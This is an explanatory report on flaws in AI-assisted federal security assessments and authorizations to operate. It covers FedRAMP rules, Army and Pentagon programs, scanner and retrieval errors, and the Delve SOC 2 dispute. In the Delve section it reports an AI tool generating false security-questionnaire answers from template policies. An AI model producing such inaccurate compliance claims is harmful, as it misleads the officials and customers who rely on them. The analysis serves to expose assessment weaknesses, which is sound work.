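# Flaws in AI Tools for Government Security Assessments, and How They Produce Misleading Authorizations

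## How governments authorize computer systems, and where AI enters

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a government official's formal decision that a computer system's remaining security risk is acceptable and that the system may run. Every U.S. federal system needs one. The authorizing official, who makes the decision and is accountable for it, usually works from a package of documents that lists the system's security measures and shows which are missing. AI tools now gather some of the evidence in these packages, assess some of the measures and draft some of the text. If their output is wrong, the official may accept a risk without knowing it exists. The result is a misleading authorization, which is formally valid but based on a false description of the system.

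### The Risk Management Framework

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems and data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's technical standards, turned that duty into a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), follows an imaginary drone program through its seven steps, which start at zero:

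0. *Prepare.* The organization sets its own policies, templates and tolerance for risk. No two do this alike. The Department of the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, and their paperwork differs.
1. *Categorize.* The program rates how sensitive the system's information is, which fixes how strict the requirements will be.
2. *Select.* The program chooses the controls that the system must have.
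3. *Implement.* Engineers put the controls in place, write the policies that go with them and upload evidence.
4. *Assess.* An assessor, who may be an outside contractor, judges the controls against the evidence.
5. *Authorize.* The authorizing official weighs the remaining risk and grants, refuses or defers the ATO. By law no contractor can take this step.
6. *Monitor.* Staff track changes to the system for as long as it runs.

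A control is a required security measure, such as multi-factor login for administrators (a password plus a second proof of identity). NIST's catalog lists more than 1,000 controls, and NIST expects agencies to choose the ones that suit the mission. Most military and intelligence systems still need several hundred. An application that runs on a platform the government has already authorized can inherit more than 80 percent of its controls from that platform instead of building them itself. The evidence for a control may be a configuration setting, a scan result, a log, a policy document or a written description of how staff do a task.

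For each control, the assessor records a finding of either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A missed gap is a control recorded as satisfied that is not in place, and a false alarm is the reverse. An engineer who sees a false alarm will usually object because it creates work, but nobody has a reason to recheck a control that passed. The assessor uses the findings to reach a determination, which is the overall conclusion about the system's risk. The authorizing official relies mainly on this determination.

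Human assessments are not a high standard to compare AI against. Carroll describes assessments that range from a phone conversation to a physical audit, and assessors who ask for hardware documents that make no sense for a cloud system. She calls the result "compliance theater," in which checklists are complete but nobody has understood the risk. Authorizing officials may have hundreds of systems and a handful of staff, so they tend to treat complete and familiar-looking paperwork as a sign of good security. This habit was already a weakness before AI, and it is a bigger one now that a language model can produce such paperwork in minutes.

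### Why agencies want automation

The usual argument is speed. Tony Brannum, associate chief information officer at the Department of Agriculture, said the federal average was 210 days from start to ATO, according to *OMB NIST Push Changes to Speed ATO Approvals Across Agencies*, a report in the government-technology publication MeriTalk. He said his own department had done it in two months in some cases.

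Outsiders cannot check the 210-day figure, though it may well be about right. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline data and found no benchmark for the whole process or any stage of it. This is partly because people start the clock at different moments. Program managers start it at contract award, authorizing officials when they receive a complete package, and contractors when they learn the requirements. Without a baseline, a claim that a tool cut authorization from months to minutes is hard to interpret, because the two figures may measure different things.

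Much of the delay may also come from work that AI would not take over. Carroll cites a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects, some of which took as long as 36 months. In more than half, waiting for credentials or access to a portal directly lengthened the schedule. She concludes from practitioners' accounts that the steps before implementation take up a disproportionate share of the time in a first authorization. Officials quoted by MeriTalk also blame culture. Victoria Yan Pillitteri of NIST said that agencies that find the ATO a bottleneck have turned a method for managing risk into a checklist. Nick Polk of the Office of Management and Budget complained that nobody in the process says either yes or no.

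Congress has meanwhile made it harder for authorizing officials to delay. Asking for one more document used to be the safe choice for an official whose career could end over a breach but not over a late system. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 set mandatory timelines for the military's ATOs and required written reasons for delays. An official with hundreds of systems, few staff and a deadline has good reason to welcome a tool that summarizes the evidence, but little time to check the summary.

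### FedRAMP and machine-readable evidence

Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a commercial cloud service is assessed once, and agencies can reuse the resulting package. One agency's acceptance of another's security assessment is called reciprocity, and it spreads flawed assessments as easily as sound ones.

FedRAMP used to call its approval an "authorization", which invited confusion with the ATO. Its Consolidated Rules for 2026 changed the word to "certification" for that reason, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A certification applies to a cloud service, whereas an ATO applies to one agency's system, which may run on that service but has its own users, data and mission. Only the agency can accept the risk of that combination. Carroll reports that program managers and contractors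 commonly mistake a cloud approval for blanket permission.

The Consolidated Rules sort certifications into four classes. Classes B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and class A is transitional, for providers that intend to move up. Providers can get certified by two routes. The older, Rev5, dates back to the program's start in 2011. The newer, FedRAMP 20x, began in 2025 and is based on Key Security Indicators, which are statements of what a secure service should achieve. The provider supports these statements with automated checks and submits them in a machine-readable format.

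FedRAMP (2026) piloted 20x at the Moderate level from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026. It received 14 qualifying submissions, issued the first pilot authorizations on March 6, and had approved six more providers by April 27. Reviews went faster when the files followed a consistent schema, the provider had defined what would count as a failed check, and the assessor had read the code behind the checks. Reading the code is especially important because an automated check tests only what its code specifies, so an assessor who accepts the result without reading it is taking the provider's word for what was tested. Assessors in the pilot also told FedRAMP that they were unsure how deep and how broad their testing should be.

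The rules took effect on July 4, 2026 for new 20x certifications, and will apply in full to existing certifications and new Rev5 ones on January 1, 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. Providers must also report quarterly on changes, accepted vulnerabilities and incidents. The official text of the rules is itself machine-readable, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the version on FedRAMP's website is for reference only.

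None of this requires AI, since ordinary software can compare a setting with a required value and give the same answer every time. But structured evidence is far easier to feed to a model than a folder of PDFs, and Carroll describes AI-assisted assessment as one of the aims of 20x.

### AI in use, announced and proposed

The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which opened on October 23, 2026, is the clearest case of AI being used in authorizations. Software companies submit code to isolated test environments, where the platform scans it for vulnerabilities, checks it against security requirements and generates standardized documents for the authorizing official, according to MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*. The Army says evaluations that took some vendors six to eight months or longer can now take minutes. When the platform opened, only vendors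 with a Defense Department access card could use it.

Army officials have described Gatekeeper's authority in two ways that do not quite match. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said in September that authorizing officials would keep the formal decision and that the platform would speed up the technical work behind it. He also said vendors would bring their own access keys for commercial AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Army’s Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval*. The company seeking approval would therefore also supply the model that examines its code. Three weeks later, Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* that officials wanted code "assessed and accredited" in minutes, and that Chiulli described success as a vendor logging in, committing code and getting a "green check mark". An official may still sign after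 the check mark appears, but how much the signature adds depends on whether that person looks at anything else.

Approvals can be this fast without a language model. As of March 2026, another Army pipeline, built by a team at Army Cyber Command, ran a fully automated assessment in about five minutes and had cut the average approval time from seven months to two hours. Wills (2026), in *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*, describes it as a set of automated checks and does not mention AI. The center's research lead says software that passes is "trusted to be secure enough" for most Army systems.

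The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has used machine learning to help with authorization paperwork. Its RapidATO project began when an adviser, Gus Borjas, searched more than 100,000 pages of security documentation by hand for text that a new system could reuse. This helped the system's team get an ATO in one month, when more than three was normal. The project then automated the search. CMS's *AI in Action* describes two engines. One works without guidance to find recurring topics and similar descriptions across more than 250 systems, and the other learns from passages that an expert has marked up. Both produce candidates, which specialists turn into reusable text. The account is undated and calls RapidATO an experiment, so it is weak evidence of what CMS runs today. Other organizations do seem to use AI for similar drafting, since one practitioner told Carroll that AI now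 draws on stores of project data to describe how a system meets each control.

The Pentagon's Software Fast Track got more attention than any of these, but less has been shown publicly. Katie Arrington, then acting chief information officer, signed the founding memo on April 24, 2025. Days later she explained that a vendor would submit a third-party assessment and a certified list of its software's components, and that a language model would then "determine if there are any anomalies". If it found none, the vendor would get a provisional ATO, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon program to speed up software acquisition set to launch*. She went further in another remark reported by MeriTalk, saying that where a submission met the requirements, "we won't have to wait on a human to review it". The DoD CIO's announcement, *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), refers to risk determinations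 led by the federal government but does not specify whether a person or a government-run model would make them.

The schedule also changed. Arrington first gave May 1, 2025 as the launch date and then, as MeriTalk (2025) reported, June 1. Her office promised a draft framework by the end of July, but the December release was a summary of more than 400 industry responses. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* lists the plan's three pillars as common tooling, outside assessment and AI-driven automation of repetitive compliance tasks. Arrington's successor, Kirsten Davies, said on June 2, 2026 that an overhaul of the Risk Management Framework and the ATO process would arrive later that year, according to MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement*. *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software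 Policy* (Vance, 2026) reports that she issued a department-wide instruction on mission software in September. There appears to be no public record of the language-model review in operation, so Software Fast Track is best treated for now as an announced use of AI.

CSET's ideas are at an even earlier stage. Carroll made five recommendations in August 2026. Two are that agencies should publish their critical controls and who may authorize what, and that military and intelligence officials should automatically accept each other's ATOs for defined classes of system. A third is to put all compliance documents into NIST's machine-readable format, with AI helping to fill them in. Under a fourth, once a system had met its critical controls, AI red teams would test it continuously by attacking it as an adversary would, replacing the checklist for the remaining controls. Under the fifth, "reciprocity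 agents" would monitor the government's stores of assessment reports and pass on new ones. If a report showed a flaw in a shared cloud service, the agent would alert the red team of each system that used the service, which would test whether the flaw mattered there.

Carroll acknowledges that the models make mistakes, that people trust them too readily, and that spies would target an agent that can read every agency's list of weaknesses. She would therefore try the reciprocity agents on low-impact, unclassified systems first and permanently exclude nuclear command and control. She argues for going ahead because assessors who work from checklists they do not understand already let serious risks through. This is persuasive about the present system, but the brief offers no measurements to show that an AI red team would let fewer of those risks through.

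### An AI-assisted assessment in five steps

These programs automate different things, but their AI-assisted assessments generally follow the same sequence. The assessment tool consists of the model, the software around it, the connections to other systems and the permissions to read them.

The tool first *collects evidence* by reading settings from the cloud account and importing scan results, logs, policies, and security plans. Some of this evidence is deterministic telemetry, meaning data that anyone with the same access could reproduce by reading it directly from the system. The rest is text that a person or a model wrote about the system.

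Next it *retrieves passages*, selecting the text the model will receive. Borjas's 100,000 pages covered about 250 security plans, or some 400 pages each, and a tool seldom gives a model the whole plan for every control. A common method cuts the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then converts the control's wording in the same way and picks the closest matches. If a tool cuts a 400-page plan into 800 passages and keeps the ten closest, the model assesses the control using little more than 1 percent of the plan.

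The third step is to *judge each control*. A language model, an AI model that reads and produces text, receives the control's wording, the passages and some instructions, and writes a finding with a short justification. For multi-factor login, it might be given an export of the login settings and a policy that requires a second proof of identity, and write that the control is satisfied. The model produces the text that its training makes likely in response to this material. It does not try to log in as an administrator unless someone has given it the means to do so.

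The tool then *combines the findings* into a determination, perhaps as a risk score, a table of weaknesses and a draft memo. This reduces the evidence to a few pages, which no longer show what the earlier steps left out or got wrong. Finally, the authorizing official *decides* with the memo at hand, several steps removed from the original evidence.

An agent can run the first four steps without a person involved between them. Agents are language models inside software that lets them open files, query systems, start scans and use the results to choose what to do next. An agent could in principle check the login settings itself, which an ordinary model cannot do. But it needs permissions to do that, and it makes many more choices that no person sees.

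In a hypothetical system with 300 controls, 285 are in place and 15 are not. If an assessment tool misses a share m of the 15 gaps and wrongly flags a share f of the 285 working controls, it produces 15 × m missed gaps and 285 × f false alarms.

Suppose m is 20 percent and f is 5 percent. The tool catches 12 gaps, misses 3 and raises about 14 false alarms, so it is right on about 94 percent of the controls. A tool that marked every control "satisfied" would be right on 285 of the 300, or 95 percent, but would miss all 15 gaps. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide when most controls are in place, and judging a tool requires knowing both error rates. With the first tool, the authorizing official reads a list of about 26 problems, more than half of them false, and has no sign from the list that three gaps are missing.

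## Incomplete, outdated or false evidence

In the worked example of 300 controls, the evidence revealed all 15 gaps, and the tool missed 20 percent of them. In practice, some gaps leave no trace in the evidence. If 3 of the 15 leave no trace and the tool still misses 20 percent of the other 12, it misses 3 + 2.4 gaps, or 36 percent of the total. Even a perfect model would miss three. A vendor that tests its model on clean, complete files will measure only the 20 percent miss rate.

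### Scans that cover part of a system

A vulnerability scanner can look for known flaws in two ways. It can send messages to a server over the network and infer from the replies which software is running, or, if it has login rights, it can sign in and inspect the installed software and settings directly. The first method can detect a web server whose replies include an old version number, but it usually misses an outdated library that doesn't itself respond to network messages.

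A wrong finding can start when someone changes the password on the scanner's account and forgets to update the scanner. The scanner can't sign in, so it checks the system only from the outside. The scan finishes normally but reports fewer flaws than last month. Scanners generally record the failed login, but often as an informational note, which is left out of an export limited to serious flaws. The model receives a short list with no critical flaws, reads it correctly, and records the control on fixing software flaws as satisfied.

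The scanner also checks only the machines on its target list. If a team opens a second cloud account and nobody adds it to the list, the scan produces no results for the servers there. Suppose a system has 1,000 servers, the list covers 900, and the scanner signs in to 800 of those. A library flaw that shows up only after login affects 5 percent of the servers both inside and outside that 800, or 50 in all. The scanner finds 40, the team patches them, and the next scan is clean although ten servers are still vulnerable.

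The flaw is probably more common on unlisted servers, because they often go unpatched. If it affected 20 percent of the 100 unlisted servers, 25 vulnerable machines would remain despite the same clean scan.

Outside scans produce false alarms too. Linux suppliers often fix a flaw in an old version of a program without changing the version number that the program reports, so the scanner still flags it. FedRAMP (2026) also counts a detected flaw as a false positive if the vulnerable code is on the machine but not running in an exploitable way. A model that has only the scan cannot distinguish these false positives from real flaws.

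All of this can happen even when the scanner works as designed and no attacker has compromised it. Most of the remedy is to report, with each scan result, how many machines exist, how many were scanned and how many the scanner could log in to. Without these counts, a reader can't tell whether "no critical flaws found" refers to one server or a thousand. The count of existing machines has to come from a source other than the scanner's own list, such as the cloud provider's billing records.

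### Software lists that do not match what runs

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program, usually with their versions and suppliers. Modern software consists largely of other people's code, and an assessor can check the list against known vulnerabilities without examining the program itself. If the list is incomplete or inaccurate, this check can miss a vulnerable component.

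Developers can produce the list of a program's components from the file that declares them, from the build process, or by inspecting the finished product. These methods can produce different lists. The file may specify "version 2 or later" without fixing which version the build uses. It will not show code that a developer copied in by hand, or the operating-system packages that come with the container in which the program runs. An engineer may also replace a component on the live system to stop an outage without updating the list.

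In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j that let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a crafted line of text. Many organizations struggled to find out whether they had the library because suppliers had packed it inside other components, which were themselves inside products. A component list that stopped at the first layer would have omitted it.

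An AI tool reads the names in a software component list, looks each one up in a vulnerability database and reports the matches. If the list omits a library, the tool never looks it up, and the absence of a match becomes evidence that the software is safe. The Pentagon's announced Software Fast Track would face this problem, since a language model would look for anomalies in a component list that the vendor supplied. If that list is well formed, the model cannot detect a missing component from the text.

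If the list includes a digital fingerprint of the finished program, software can check that the same file is running on the live system, which catches a list made for last year's version. A matching fingerprint does not show that the list is complete, because checking that requires someone to inspect the program itself. A list may also include a library that the program never loads, and every flaw in that library then becomes a possible false alarm.

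### Missing and late vulnerability records

Even a perfect component list must be checked against a record of known flaws. A newly reported flaw receives an identifier in a public catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies the entry and has traditionally added a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products. Many tools rely on that product list to match a flaw to a system.

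NIST's analysts have not kept up with the entries in its vulnerability database. They cut back sharply on analysis in February 2024, and a large backlog built up. In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyze every entry. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software, as defined by a 2021 executive order. The database still lists the other entries, but they may wait indefinitely for NIST's analysis. A single completeness percentage would therefore hide the difference between the list of entries, which is close to complete, and the analysis of them, which is deliberately incomplete.

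An unanalyzed CVE entry can cause an assessment tool to miss a published flaw. Suppose a system uses version 4.1 of a file-transfer program, and a researcher has published a serious flaw in it. The CVE entry describes the flaw in prose, but nobody has added the list of affected products. The tool searches for version 4.1 and gets no results, just as it would for a program with no known flaws. Unless the software around the model distinguishes "not analyzed" from "nothing found", nothing in the model's input shows that the result may be wrong.

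Late records have the same effect until they arrive. If a flaw becomes public on day 1 and its product data arrives on day 60, a check on day 30 won't report it. That result matches the database on day 30, but an authorizing official may still be relying on it months later.

NIST prioritizes software that federal agencies use, which gives them some protection. Software suppliers also publish their own warnings, the organizations that create CVE entries can add scores and product data, and commercial scanners maintain their own checks. A tool that uses several of these sources will miss less than one that queries the NVD alone. Coverage is weakest for unusual software, because few people outside the agency have a reason to analyze it.

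A tool must also decide which of the flaws it finds matter most. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which can issue binding orders to civilian agencies, addressed this in June 2026 with Binding Operational Directive 26-04, *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, which bases the order of patching on risk. It defines a "known exploited vulnerability", a term FedRAMP has adopted, as any flaw in CISA's catalog of those that attackers have already used. An attack can therefore make a flaw urgent whatever its severity score. Tools may also use scores that predict future attacks, though someone could manipulate those scores.

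FedRAMP's rules rely on facts that no public database contains. A flaw is "likely exploitable" if a likely attacker could reach it and would probably do harm if they knew about it. At a minimum, this includes any flaw that an automated program could exploit over the internet without logging in. Providers also estimate the combined damage a flaw could do to all the agencies that use the service.

Whether an attacker can reach a flaw depends on the system's layout, so a wrong network diagram can lead to a wrong priority. Under FedRAMP's definition, a logging server with no direct connection to the internet is still internet-reachable if it processes text that strangers typed into a public website, because a harmful input can reach it indirectly. A flaw in the Log4j logging library allowed this kind of attack. If the diagram leaves out that path, a tool that relies on it may rank the server's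 flaws too low, even with accurate data on the flaws themselves.

### Documents about controls nobody operates

NIST's assessment guide gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing people, and testing the control. A language model that receives a folder of files can do only part of the first. This limit matters most for controls that people carry out, such as a quarterly review of who has access to a system.

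Suppose a policy that a manager signed two years ago requires managers to review access every quarter. The person who did the reviews has since left, and nobody took over. Retrieval finds the policy because its wording closely matches the control's, and the model quotes the requirement and records "satisfied". The quotation is accurate, so a human checker who opens the cited page will agree with the finding. The checker would have found the gap only by looking for records of the last few reviews or talking to the manager.

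Templates and reused text make false evidence easier to produce. Reusing another system's description, as in CMS's RapidATO project, saves time when both systems work the same way. If they differ, the reused passage describes the second system falsely, and it may still read better than an accurate one written from scratch.

Officials have worried about unreliable security evidence since well before language models. FedRAMP quotes a 1990 NIST review of agencies' security plans in its background to RFC-0024, a proposal on machine-readable packages. The reviewers could not tell whether the plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP made much the same complaint in 2026, that a person writes a justification for each control in text with no direct link to the system, and another person reads it.

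Accurate text also goes out of date. FedRAMP uses "drift" for changes that move a system away from its intended and assessed state, such as a new privilege or a different software version. RFC-0024 proposed that providers update their packages by the end of the month after a significant change. Many commenters asked for more time, and FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) relaxed the plan. Providers at class D, the highest level, would add significant changes to the package twice a year. They must notify customers of changes through a separate process, but an AI tool that reads only the package could rely on a description about six months old.

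### The Delve affair

A dispute over the start-up Delve shows what false evidence could look like on a large scale. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A SOC 2 Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, so it should reflect months of real activity.

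In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused Delve of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyzed 575 leaked files, 494 of them SOC 2 reports and 81 of them forms for another standard. The same awkward sentence about cloud infrastructure appeared in 493 of the SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver also alleged that draft reports contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had even described its business, and that audit firms then approved the reports without real checks.

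Delve denied this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that independent licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that shared wording is normal when many clients adopt the same controls. It described its ready-made policies and board minutes as starting points for clients to edit.

That explanation could account for the shared sentence, but it works less well for the test results. DeepDelver found that all 259 Type II reports said the auditor could not test certain controls because the client had reported no security incidents, made no significant changes to key roles and lost no customers whose data it had to delete. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word in every report. Under the control on cybersecurity insurance, every report had a conclusion about incidents instead of insurance.

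A rough calculation shows that the staffing results would be unlikely if auditors had really looked. If each client independently had a 90 percent chance of going through the audit period without a significant change in key roles, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.9 to the power of 259, or about one in 700 billion. If each had a 99 percent chance, which seems high for young companies, the figure would still be only about 7 percent.

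The calculation does not prove that the final reports were false. Delve described the leaked documents as drafts, which might contain default text that an auditor later replaces. According to Delve, a draft report exists before the auditor tests the controls. The two sides disagree about what happened next, and comparing the drafts with the signed final versions would largely settle the dispute.

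Delve conceded some points within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve dropped some audit firms, offered clients free new audits and halted any automation that touched audit work. Kaushik still called the posts a smear campaign based on stolen data, but he confirmed that the leaked spreadsheet was Delve's own audit tracker, which makes it less likely that the files were all forged. In an earlier email to clients, which DeepDelver reproduced, he had blamed the spreadsheet's exposure on human error.

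The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory by early April. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve* reported that Delve and the accelerator had parted ways. Neither event establishes whether the audits were real, and no regulator or court appears to have publicly ruled on that.

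Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the accounting profession's response to the general problem, though it does not mention Delve. The response is new guidance from the American Institute of CPAs, which oversees peer reviews of audit firms. Under the guidance, SOC 2 engagements fail to meet professional standards if they produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because the firm did not tailor them to the client. Reviewers who see warning signs may compare about five engagements, since a single file is often not enough.

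An AI model that read any one of the 494 reports would have found a complete document with a test and a conclusion for each control. The pattern appeared only when someone compared hundreds of reports, but an agency normally reviews one package at a time.

Language models played a small part in the alleged fraud. DeepDelver described the product as having almost no AI. Kaushik disputed this, noting that by DeepDelver's own account, Delve's AI had answered about 70 percent of a customer's security questionnaire. But DeepDelver's complaint was that those answers were false. According to the post, the AI relied on the company's template policies and so generated answers for a prospective customer stating that the company managed its employees' devices centrally, had undergone a 200-hour penetration test and regularly rehearsed restoring its backups. If the account is accurate, the errors came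 from the template policies rather than from the model misreading them.

### How such reports could reach the government

SOC 2 is a commercial audit, and no agency has to accept one in place of its own assessment. However, Kaushik wrote in the email to clients that many of them used the reports to prove compliance to large companies and "federal institutions". DeepDelver claimed that some clients served national defense interests, but did not show that any agency had relied on a false report.

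In January 2026, FedRAMP's RFC-0022, *Leveraging External Frameworks*, proposed accepting outside audits such as SOC 2 for an entry-level designation. The proposal is appealing because many cloud companies already have a SOC 2 report, and a second full assessment is expensive. According to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026), the program published its initial response on March 3, about two weeks before DeepDelver's post.

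Under the final rules, released on June 24, an outside audit alone cannot produce a certification. The two paths to certification are through a sponsoring agency or directly through FedRAMP. Initial certification follows a full FedRAMP assessment, in which FedRAMP is the final assessor. Class A remains the entry level and provides only "minimal assurance". A bad SOC 2 report poses less risk than it would have if FedRAMP accepted such reports directly, but some risk may remain because the definitions do not specify how much weight a report can carry as evidence in a class A assessment.

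Evidence about suppliers can also be incomplete. A certified cloud service may depend on other companies' services that are not certified. Since November 2, 2026, FedRAMP's public marketplace has listed a service's dependencies and separated the certified ones from the rest, so an agency can see which suppliers to examine. For an uncertified supplier, a SOC 2 report may well be the best evidence the agency can get, and an AI tool that summarizes the package could present the report's existence as proof that the supplier is secure.

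### Deterministic telemetry

FedRAMP mainly addresses unreliable documents by replacing them, where possible, with data from the system itself. RFC-0024, published in January 2026, defined deterministic telemetry as verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and represents "a factual and reproducible observation" of a system's attributes. A setting that software reads from a cloud account would qualify, but a written description of that setting would not, regardless of who wrote it.

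FedRAMP added a note that generative AI outputs "do not constitute a factual record of the system state" and that providers must not use them to produce deterministic telemetry. This is sound, because a language model asked whether a database is encrypted produces likely text without measuring anything. The text may be right, but a second run can give a different answer. The proposal would phase out both human-written narratives and machine-written imitations of them.

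The obligation to use telemetry was weak from the start. Under the proposal, providers "should" use it in place of narratives where feasible, and FedRAMP acknowledged that it had left this vague on purpose. As an incentive, the proposal included a warning for providers that did not generate their diagrams from telemetry. Their marketplace listings would state that the diagrams were "artisanal artifacts and may be unreliable".

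Most public comments raised concerns about how complex the wider plan would be to adopt. In its March 25 notice, FedRAMP kept the preference for telemetry only for Rev5's two higher levels, classes C and D, where it would "strongly encourage" the practice. Comprehensive machine-readable packages would become mandatory only for class D. For existing services, FedRAMP moved the deadline from the first annual assessment after September 30, 2026 to the first one after November 1, 2027. It also dropped the requirement for diagrams, along with the proposed warning label.

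| Stage | Definition of deterministic telemetry | Use in Rev5 packages |
|---|---|---|
| RFC-0024, January 2026 | Introduced, with the bar on generative AI | Providers "should" use it where feasible |
| Notice, March 2026 | Not restated | Strongly encouraged for classes C and D |
| Final rules, June 2026 | Same words, same bar | Definition binding wherever a rule uses the term |

The definition therefore stayed the same, but there was less pressure to use it. The newer 20x route relies more heavily on measured outcomes, but FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at class C only on November 2, 2026. Most packages that agencies read today are still largely prose.

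The ban on AI covers only the production of telemetry. A provider can still use a model to draft the surrounding text, and an agency can still use one to judge the data. A package can therefore contain perfect telemetry and a generated summary that misreads it.

### Reproducible data that is still wrong

Reproducibility protects against invention and some kinds of careless reading, but a reproducible check can still test the wrong thing. For example, a script meant to verify that administrators use multi-factor login may read the login service's settings and confirm that everyone in the "administrators" group needs a second proof of identity. Anyone who runs it again gets the same result. But if an emergency account is outside the group, and the main database has its own local administrator who signs in with only a password, the finding that all administrators use multi-factor login is false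 even though the settings data is accurate.

The script may also read the wrong system. Development teams often keep a test copy with nearly identical names and settings, and a check of that copy will pass every day whatever happens on the live system. Or the script may check only part of the system, like the scanner that signed in to 800 of 1,000 servers. FedRAMP's definition requires an authoritative source, which should exclude the test copy, but it doesn't require the data to cover the whole system. Coverage depends on a separate rule, the Minimum Assessment Scope, and on whether the provider has applied it correctly.

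Controls that consist of human work are even harder to verify. A training database can show that 100 percent of employees completed a security course, and a query will return the same figure each time, but that figure only measures whether someone marked the course as complete. DeepDelver alleged that Delve marked checks as passed for employees who had done nothing. If an automated query had collected those entries, the results would still have been reproducible. The provider usually decides first whether such a database counts as authoritative, and an assessor then has to challenge that judgment under rules that FedRAMP sets.

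An assessment tool can reduce these errors if it does not treat missing evidence as a sign that a control is satisfied. It would need the source, the date and the share of the system covered for each item of evidence, and would withhold "satisfied" if any of these were missing. NIST's assessment guide already allows assessors to record "other than satisfied" when they lack sufficient information.

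The stricter rule also produces more false alarms. In the 300-control example, suppose it exposes the 3 hidden gaps but also flags 30 working controls whose evidence is incomplete. The agency then has to investigate 33 controls to find three real problems. The extra work may be worthwhile for a system that holds sensitive data, but an official with hundreds of systems and a legal deadline would be strongly tempted to turn the rule off.

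## Errors a language model makes when it judges a security control

A language model can reach a wrong finding even when the evidence is genuine and complete. Suppose a control requires an agency to disable a person's accounts within one day of that person leaving. According to the access chapter of the system's 400-page security plan, a central login service disables accounts as soon as the personnel office records a departure. But according to page 312, in an appendix on the reporting database, contractors have separate logins to that database, and the vendor reviews those logins when the contract comes up for renewal. A contractor who leaves in March could keep access until the following January. The right finding is "other than satisfied", and the plan contains everything an assessor needs to reach it.

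The tool can still report a finding of "satisfied" if it retrieves the wrong passages, or if the model misjudges the right ones and writes a plausible justification.

### When retrieval leaves out the decisive passage

The exception on page 312 is hard to find because it shares a passage with several paragraphs about backups and report schedules. The tool ranks whole passages, so a single sentence on contractor logins barely affects the rank. The control's wording is much closer to that of the access chapter, the account policy and a staff training slide. If the tool keeps ten passages and the appendix passage ranks fortieth, the model never receives the exception. The ten passages are consistent with one another, so nothing in them suggests that anything is missing.

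Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, measured how well retrieval works on government security controls. They used 1,007 controls from NIST's catalog and the real security policies of two unnamed organizations, which were 356 and 395 pages long. Two security researchers labeled each control as fully, partly or not covered by the policies. The paper's tool, PACE, split the policies into passages of roughly 400 words and ranked them by similarity to each control.

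In a sample of 200 controls per organization, the top-ranked passage was relevant to the control 71.5 percent of the time at one organization and 68.5 percent at the other. It contained enough information to judge the control 69 percent of the time at the first and 65.5 percent at the second. A tool that relied on the top passage alone would therefore have lacked enough information to judge about a third of the controls.

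The model was much less accurate when it was given the full documents instead of retrieved passages. At the first organization, accuracy was 54.6 percent without retrieval and 70.2 percent with it. Accuracy reached 90.7 percent when the tool also judged coverage in a separate step before listing gaps. The comparison used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Current models handle long documents better, so skipping retrieval probably reduces accuracy less now.

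*Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (Yarotskyi, Pereira and Campos, 2026) reports a similar trade-off with program code. The researchers asked five models from 2025 or earlier whether 42 Java functions followed 16 secure-coding practices. A model that saw one function at a time could not check the character-encoding settings, which Java applications usually keep elsewhere. When the researchers added the code of every function that the first one called, the share of cases GPT-4.1 classified correctly, averaged over the three possible answers, fell from 85 to 73 percent. The extra code seems to have made the relevant lines harder for the model to find.

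A model's judgment of a control can also depend on the retrieval software, which selects the passages the model reads. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on the 93 controls of the international standard ISO 27002. The models had about 2 to 14 billion parameters and ran on an ordinary processor. For each control, they received five passages of up to about 190 words each. The study used 12 retrieval setups and compared the models' 26,784 judgments with those of certified auditors on three real sets of policies. The best model, Granite 4.1 with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the auditors between 75.6 and 80.6 percent of the time, depending on the setup. An agency that updates its retrieval software may therefore get different findings from the same model and evidence.

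In the contractor example, a second search for exceptions would probably help more than a longer list of passages. The tool could look for every system with its own logins and check how each one removes accounts. But someone has to anticipate that separate logins might exist, which takes the kind of knowledge an experienced assessor has.

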